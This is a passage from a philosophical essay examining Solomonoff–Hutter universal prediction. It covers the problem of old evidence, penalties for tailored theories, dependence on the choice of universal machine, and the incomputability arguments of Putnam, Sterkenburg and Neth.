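Hutter's universal prior gives an answer for any choice of background data, but it does not determine which other data to keep. Astronomers studied Mercury again because of the anomaly. If the record still contains their later reports, adding Le Verrier's result changes almost nothing. If it leaves them out, someone has to decide what else depended on that result. Pregel raises the same difficulty for attempts to imagine the evidence away.

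### What Einstein found out

Howson recounts that Einstein had heart palpitations when he discovered that the anomaly followed from the theory. Garber thought this discovery was what confirmed the theory. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent such discoveries because it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start. Garber therefore treated "T entails E" as a statement that a scientist can doubt. He proved that, for some consistent degrees of belief, learning this statement raises the probability of T even though E is already certain.

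This shows that confirmation is possible, but not under what conditions it happens. Richard Jeffrey proposed conditions in the same year. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, repeats John Earman's objection to them: if T seems as likely to entail E as to entail not-E, learning that T entails E must at least double the probability of T, so no theory that starts above 1/2 can meet them. Sprenger offers weaker conditions, but they describe a scientist who has not yet learned E. Pregel replies that Einstein already knew E, so Sprenger has solved a different problem. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax Garber's assumptions differently, replacing entailment with the broader claim that T explains E satisfactorily.

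Howson rejects this approach. He finds it bizarre that the mathematical fact that T entails E should confirm a theory about gravity. Discovering this fact made physicists more confident in the theory, but a drug might do the same without being evidence for it. Howson insists that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory, not the discovery of the entailment.

Hutter's theory does not account for the discovery that general relativity explains Mercury's motion. Each hypothesis in the universal class assigns a probability to every possible string of data, and the ideal reasoner knows all these probabilities. Such a reasoner could not have general relativity and only later find out that it explains Mercury. Hutter could reply that his theory sets a standard of rationality and does not describe physicists. Howson defends the idealization similarly, noting that nobody weakens deductive logic because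 people cannot recognize every logical truth. Pregel, however, thinks that if scientists fall far short of the ideal and science still succeeds, the ideal is hardly the only rational method. For example, Copernicus showed that a sun-centred system explains the apparent backward motion of the planets eighteen centuries after Aristarchus had proposed such a system. Howson's defence seems enough for judging whether Mercury's motion supports general relativity, but it does not explain the change in Einstein's confidence.

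### Theories made to fit

A theory proposed after the evidence is known may have been built to fit it. Hutter claims that the universal prior automatically penalizes this kind of cheating. If someone constructs theory H from evidence E, then K(H) is at least about K(E), whereas a theory invented from scratch can be much simpler. *Problem of Old Evidence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a fictional Dr. Bad, who tailors a theory of gravity to Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory is too concise to contain hidden information about Mercury. On this view, we don't need to count only predictions made in advance, a rule that the entry suggests may seem crude and wasteful.

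Suppose a 200-bit law generates 1,000 bits of data. A program that stores the data is at least 1,000 bits long, so comparing the two programs gives odds of at least 2^800 to 1 in favour of the law. But the universal prior of a hypothesis depends on its *shortest* description, and the stored table can be described much more briefly by a program that runs the law for the first n observations and then does something else. This program is only about K(n) bits longer than the law. If 20 bits are enough to state n and the switch, the odds in favour of the law fall to about a million to 1, and none of the first n observations can improve them. Nelson Goodman's "grue" hypothesis, on which emeralds are green until some date and blue afterwards, has this form.

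Hutter's inequality therefore shows less than it seems to, because apart from the bits needed to state n, it holds for *every* deterministic theory that implies the data exactly, however its author found it. If a 200-bit law generates the data, then K(E) is also not much more than 200. The penalty is for long descriptions, not for fitting the data, so a theorist who finds a short law by studying the data incurs no extra penalty. Garber, by contrast, holds that when a scientist designs a theory to account for E, the theory's initial probability already reflects the fit, so pointing it out later does not raise that probability.

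Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the penalty with the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to save circular orbits, which they contrast with Copernicus's more elegant system. Copernicus also used circular motions and epicycles, so Kepler's ellipses would have made a better contrast.

Mercury is a harder test because the number to be explained, 43, takes only six bits to write in binary. A theory that keeps Newton's laws and adds "turn Mercury's orbit by a further 43 arcseconds per century" might take only a few dozen more bits to describe than Newton's. Nobody has shown that general relativity has a shorter description than this patched theory. Other evidence clearly separates the two, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the 1919 eclipse, which the patched theory gets wrong.

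Hutter's treatment of background knowledge creates another difficulty. A forecaster who already knows y may replace K(H) with K(H | y), the length of the shortest program for H when the machine can also read y. Hutter intends y to include all of the forecaster's prior knowledge, which in 1915 included the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If y contains the evidence, a theory that reproduces the evidence and then makes simple predictions needs only a short instruction to copy the evidence from y. The program doesn't need to specify n either, because the machine can count the observations in y, so the penalty for fitting the theory to the evidence disappears.

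Hutter's other method is to place y before the new observations and start from the original prior. If y is long enough, this makes predictions less dependent on the machine. With this method the evidence counts only as data, so the penalty remains. Rathmanner and Hutter call the two methods "theoretically nearly equivalent", but they are not equivalent for a theory copied from the evidence. With the 20-bit figure above, the second method still favours the law by about a million to 1, while the first no longer guarantees it any advantage.

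## The choice of universal machine and the limits of computation

Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior and M all depend on the choice of universal machine, and no program can calculate any of them exactly. Hutter lists both facts among the remaining problems in the closing discussion of the 2007 paper, along with the poor guarantees for short sequences.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

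A universal machine U can imitate any other machine V once it has read a translator, which is a program describing how V works. Put a translator of c bits in front of V's shortest program for a string x, and the result is a program that makes U output x. For every string x, therefore,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

If V is also universal, the same holds with U and V swapped, usually with a different constant. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered this invariance theorem in the 1960s. The theorem also applies to the universal distribution, where M_U(x) is at least 2^−c times M_V(x).

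For two machines chosen in advance, c stays fixed as the strings get longer, so the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. But Sterkenburg points out that the difference can be any size if the string is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards. Markus Müller's 2006 paper *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which the string records a million tosses of a fair coin. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for this string, so it gives the string a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. The machine can be altered so that the input 0 makes it print the string, while any input starting with 1 makes it run the remaining bits as before. The altered machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

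The same alteration works with ravens, where 1 stands for a black raven and 0 for a raven of any other color. For any chosen number n, we can define a machine V that prints n ones and then zeros forever if the first bit of its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine U. V can therefore do everything U can, using programs one bit longer.

On random input, each branch has probability 1/2. Suppose M_U gives n ones a probability of 0.1. Then

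M_V(n ones) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.55

M_V gives n black ravens a probability of at most 0.55, and at least 0.5 of this comes from inputs that print a zero next. After n black ravens, M_V therefore gives a non-black raven a probability of at least 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If the next raven is black, the inputs beginning with 0 no longer contribute, and M_V gives every continuation exactly half the probability that M_U gives it. This factor of one half cancels when the predictions are calculated, so M_V and M_U make the same predictions from then on.

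The critic can point out that n might be ten or a billion. No number of black ravens makes every universal machine predict that the next will be black, and after n black ravens M_V assigns "all ravens are black" a probability of at most 9%. Hutter can reply that one more raven removes the disagreement completely.

Longer translators allow more bad predictions. Suppose a machine produces one black raven and then only white ones on input 0, two black ravens and then only white ones on input 10, three on input 110, and so on up to fifty, while an input that starts with fifty 1s runs the rest on U. After each of the first fifty black ravens, this machine gives the next raven a probability of at least 1/2 of being non-black. Reaching U takes fifty bits, and each extra bit allows one more bad prediction. Hutter describes a constant of 100 as reasonable, and "maybe even" 2^30, which is about a billion.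 With a constant of that size, a forecaster could give a white raven at least an even chance after each of a billion black ones.

V's 0-branch is Goodman's "grue" hypothesis with ravens in place of emeralds. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines that favour such hypotheses "gruesome". In Python, a two-line loop prints endless zeros, but printing ten zeros and then endless ones takes a counter and a second loop. The unchanging string is therefore simpler in Python, but the switching string would be simpler in a language with the switch as a basic command. Goodman made the same point about English. If "bleen" means blue until the switch date and green afterwards, then green things are grue until that date and bleen afterwards.

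Goodman asked which prediction is reasonable before the date in the definition of "grue", when "green" and "grue" both fit every observation so far. Every universal machine gives some weight to both hypotheses, so observations after that date will distinguish between them. The machines' eventual agreement doesn't answer Goodman's question, and after any given date has passed, there are still similar hypotheses with later dates.

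### Looking for a natural machine

Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator. He replies that natural universal machines have translators of reasonable length, and that putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new observations makes the predictions depend less on the choice of machine.

Background data do defeat V as it stands, since a record of all science does not begin with n ones, but they don't defeat a version of V tailored to them. Suppose y is the record, and the first bit 0 now makes the machine output y, then n ones, then zeros for ever. U gives a string as complicated as y a minute probability, so after y and n black ravens the tailored machine makes a white raven almost certain. A longer record makes this worse, although one further black raven still corrects the prediction. Hutter's reply therefore works only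 if machines tailored to the data can be excluded as unnatural.

The two machines are at least asymmetric, since the tailored machine imitates U after reading a single bit, whereas U needs a translator that contains y to imitate the tailored machine. Müller tried to turn this asymmetry into a measure of naturalness. A universal machine that has read one bit of its input behaves like another machine, which may itself be universal, so random bits produce a random walk among universal machines. Machines that are hard to imitate should turn up rarely. If the proportion of time spent at each machine converged, those proportions could serve as weights, and averaging over all machines with these weights would give each string a probability that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

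The proportions do not settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits and turns into the next machine unless all the bits are zeros. The probability of moving along the chain forever is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29, so the walk has at least that probability of never returning to where it started.

A second proof shows why. For every machine there is another that produces the same outputs, but with the strings renamed by some computable rule that shuffles them. Renaming the outputs of all the machines in this way doesn't change which machines imitate which, so a string and its new name must have the same probability. Any string can swap names with infinitely many others, so they must all have the same probability, which can only be zero.

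Some smaller collections of machines have settled proportions, but renaming the outputs of such a collection gives another that is equally good. Müller compares this to describing the particles in a box of gas, where one can list the positions first or the velocities first. He concludes that neither his approach nor any similar one can remove machine dependence completely. His theorems cover only his own construction, and the claim about similar approaches rests on the informal argument about renaming. Still, anyone who wants to single out a machine has to explain why one way of naming the data is better than another.

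According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff long regarded the choice of universal machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice, but in his later writings he accepted it as a subjective way to include prior information. Carnap had made a similar change in 1952, when he replaced his single preferred measure of confirmation with a range of them.

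### Whether simplicity does any work

Machine V shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a prior. Switching from U to V halves every weight in U's prior and gives the other half to "n black ravens, then white ones". Nobody would call the result an objective prior if it were presented as a list of weights.

Sterkenburg uses this equivalence against a popular argument for Occam's razor. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity presents Solomonoff's theory as showing that "compression is almost always the best strategy" in prediction. The argument is that universal distributions favour continuations that keep the data compressible, and their predictions converge to the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

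"In essentially every case" means whenever the source of the data is effective, i.e. some program can approximate its probabilities from below. If every choice of machine is allowed, preferring compressible data only means giving some weight to every effective source and none to anything else. On these readings, the argument's conclusion is that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. That is true, but a mixture of any countable list of hypotheses is reliable if the truth is on the list, whether or not the hypotheses are simple.

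The error bound for any prior is −ln w(μ), so a forecaster learns fastest the hypotheses that started with the most weight. A defender might argue that simplicity must help because the bound is smaller for simple sources, but it is smaller only because the prior gave those sources more weight. On V, the switch to white ravens is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, and V has all the general guarantees that U has.

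Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that short programs are not essential to the definition. Feeding machines the tosses of a biased coin yields exactly the same class of universal distributions. If the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, the ten-bit input 1111111111 has a probability of about 0.35 and the two-bit input 00 has a probability of 0.01, so shorter inputs are no longer always more probable. The distributions keep the dominance that makes their predictions reliable, so it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. This criticism of the proof seems right, though it leaves open whether scientists have other reasons to prefer simple theories.

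### Competing with every computable predictor

Any prediction method that people can use is presumably computable, even if the world is not. Sterkenburg ended the 2016 paper by suggesting that M might be the best anyone can do, and compared this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method does, having given up trying to prove that it succeeds.

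Hutter has a result of this kind for log loss, where the loss of each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. A prediction that gave that symbol probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. By dominance, M's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of a computable mixture by at most about the length of the program for that mixture. The proof does not depend on the true source, so the result holds even if the source is incomputable.

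If a coin's chance of heads is an incomputable number, the expected log loss of Laplace's rule over a million tosses is about 10 bits higher than that of predicting with the true chance. If a 100-bit program computes Laplace's rule, M's extra loss is at most about 110 bits, which is still tiny per toss. Hutter's claim that M is superior or equal to every computable mixture therefore holds only up to an additive constant, here 100 bits. If the true chance is computable, M's extra loss eventually stops growing, while that of Laplace's rule does not. But for a chance that takes 20 bits to describe, M's guarantee becomes better than that of Laplace's rule only after about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) tosses.

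The larger difficulty is that M does not belong to the class of methods it is compared with. In a 1963 objection to Carnap, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probability for the next symbol and adding the less likely symbol (0 if there is a tie). The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

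Applied to Laplace's rule, the recipe starts with a tie, so the first symbol is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. That restores the tie, and the next symbol is 0 again. The resulting sequence, 010101…, has an obvious pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

M learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) concludes that Levin's enlarged class does not provide an escape from this argument. A program can approximate M(x) from below, as that class allows, but a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down.

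Jan Leike and Hutter first proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a program existed, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program computes a lower bound above 1/2 on M's probability that the next bit is 1, and then writing a 0. The program must eventually find such a bound, because M would learn the computable sequence that continues with 1s forever. Repeating these steps forever produces a computable sequence in which M gives every 0 a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the fact that M learns all computable sequences.

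A program can still produce estimates that reach M's prediction in the limit, but with no sign along the way of whether they are getting closer. A forecaster has to stop and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable method, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. If no program could make that decision, it is hard to see how the forecaster could. Admitting all predictors that can be approximated in this weaker way doesn't help, because a version of the same argument applies to them, and so on up the hierarchy of ever less computable methods. Sterkenburg argues that if a universal prediction method must both be computable and learn everything, M fails, and the right conclusion is that no such method exists, rather than that M is the best available compromise.

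### The gold standard and Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff and Hutter knew that M was incomputable, and offered it as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. A version of M with limits on program length and running time approaches M as the limits rise. Hutter lists several approximations, including ordinary file compressors such as Lempel–Ziv, and reports that they have worked on a wide range of problems. Philosophers study perfectly rational belief on the understanding that an ideal may be useful even if nobody can meet it.

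Sterkenburg objects that this standard rules out no computable method, because for any such method one can design a universal machine and a set of limits on which it counts as an approximation to M. Every approximation, however generous its limits, also loses the ability to learn all computable sequences, which was the reason for admiring M. The remaining advice is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and one hardly needs the mathematics for that. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks with random settings favour functions that are simple by a Lempel–Ziv-based measure, and they noted a resemblance to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but sees in it one particular bias, which may suit some data and not others.

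The defender could instead fix a machine and a method of approximation openly, before seeing any data. The gold standard would then have definite content, but the choice would need its own justification.

Neth argues that the usual defences of the theory also undermine each other. When critics complain that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that all universal distributions converge. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supports this answer. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, then their predictions about everything still unobserved converge with probability 1 under each prior. Normalized universal distributions meet this condition because each dominates the others. There are exceptional sequences on which two of them never come to agree, but Neth does not press this point because all Bayesian convergence theorems allow such exceptions.

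Critics object that M is incomputable, and defenders answer that people can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between priors, so the condition for convergence can fail.

Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule, and another splits the prior equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the symbols alternate for ever. Both priors are computable, so on Sterkenburg's argument either could be regarded as an approximation to M. If the data are 010101…, the second forecaster soon becomes almost certain of each next symbol, while the first stays close to 1/2. The first always gives probability 0 to the alternation lasting for ever, while the second's probability for it approaches 1, so the same evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. Michael Nielsen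 and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that, in general, if one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give some probability to this kind of polarization.

Defenders could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. The approximations would then all exclude the same computable sequences from the start, which is just the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

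They could also say that their real prior is M and that they use the approximation only to report it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior, since a computer could presumably do whatever either does with its beliefs. The doubt is reasonable, though it depends on what it takes to have a prior, which Neth leaves open. None of this is a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a guarantee that people with different priors would agree.
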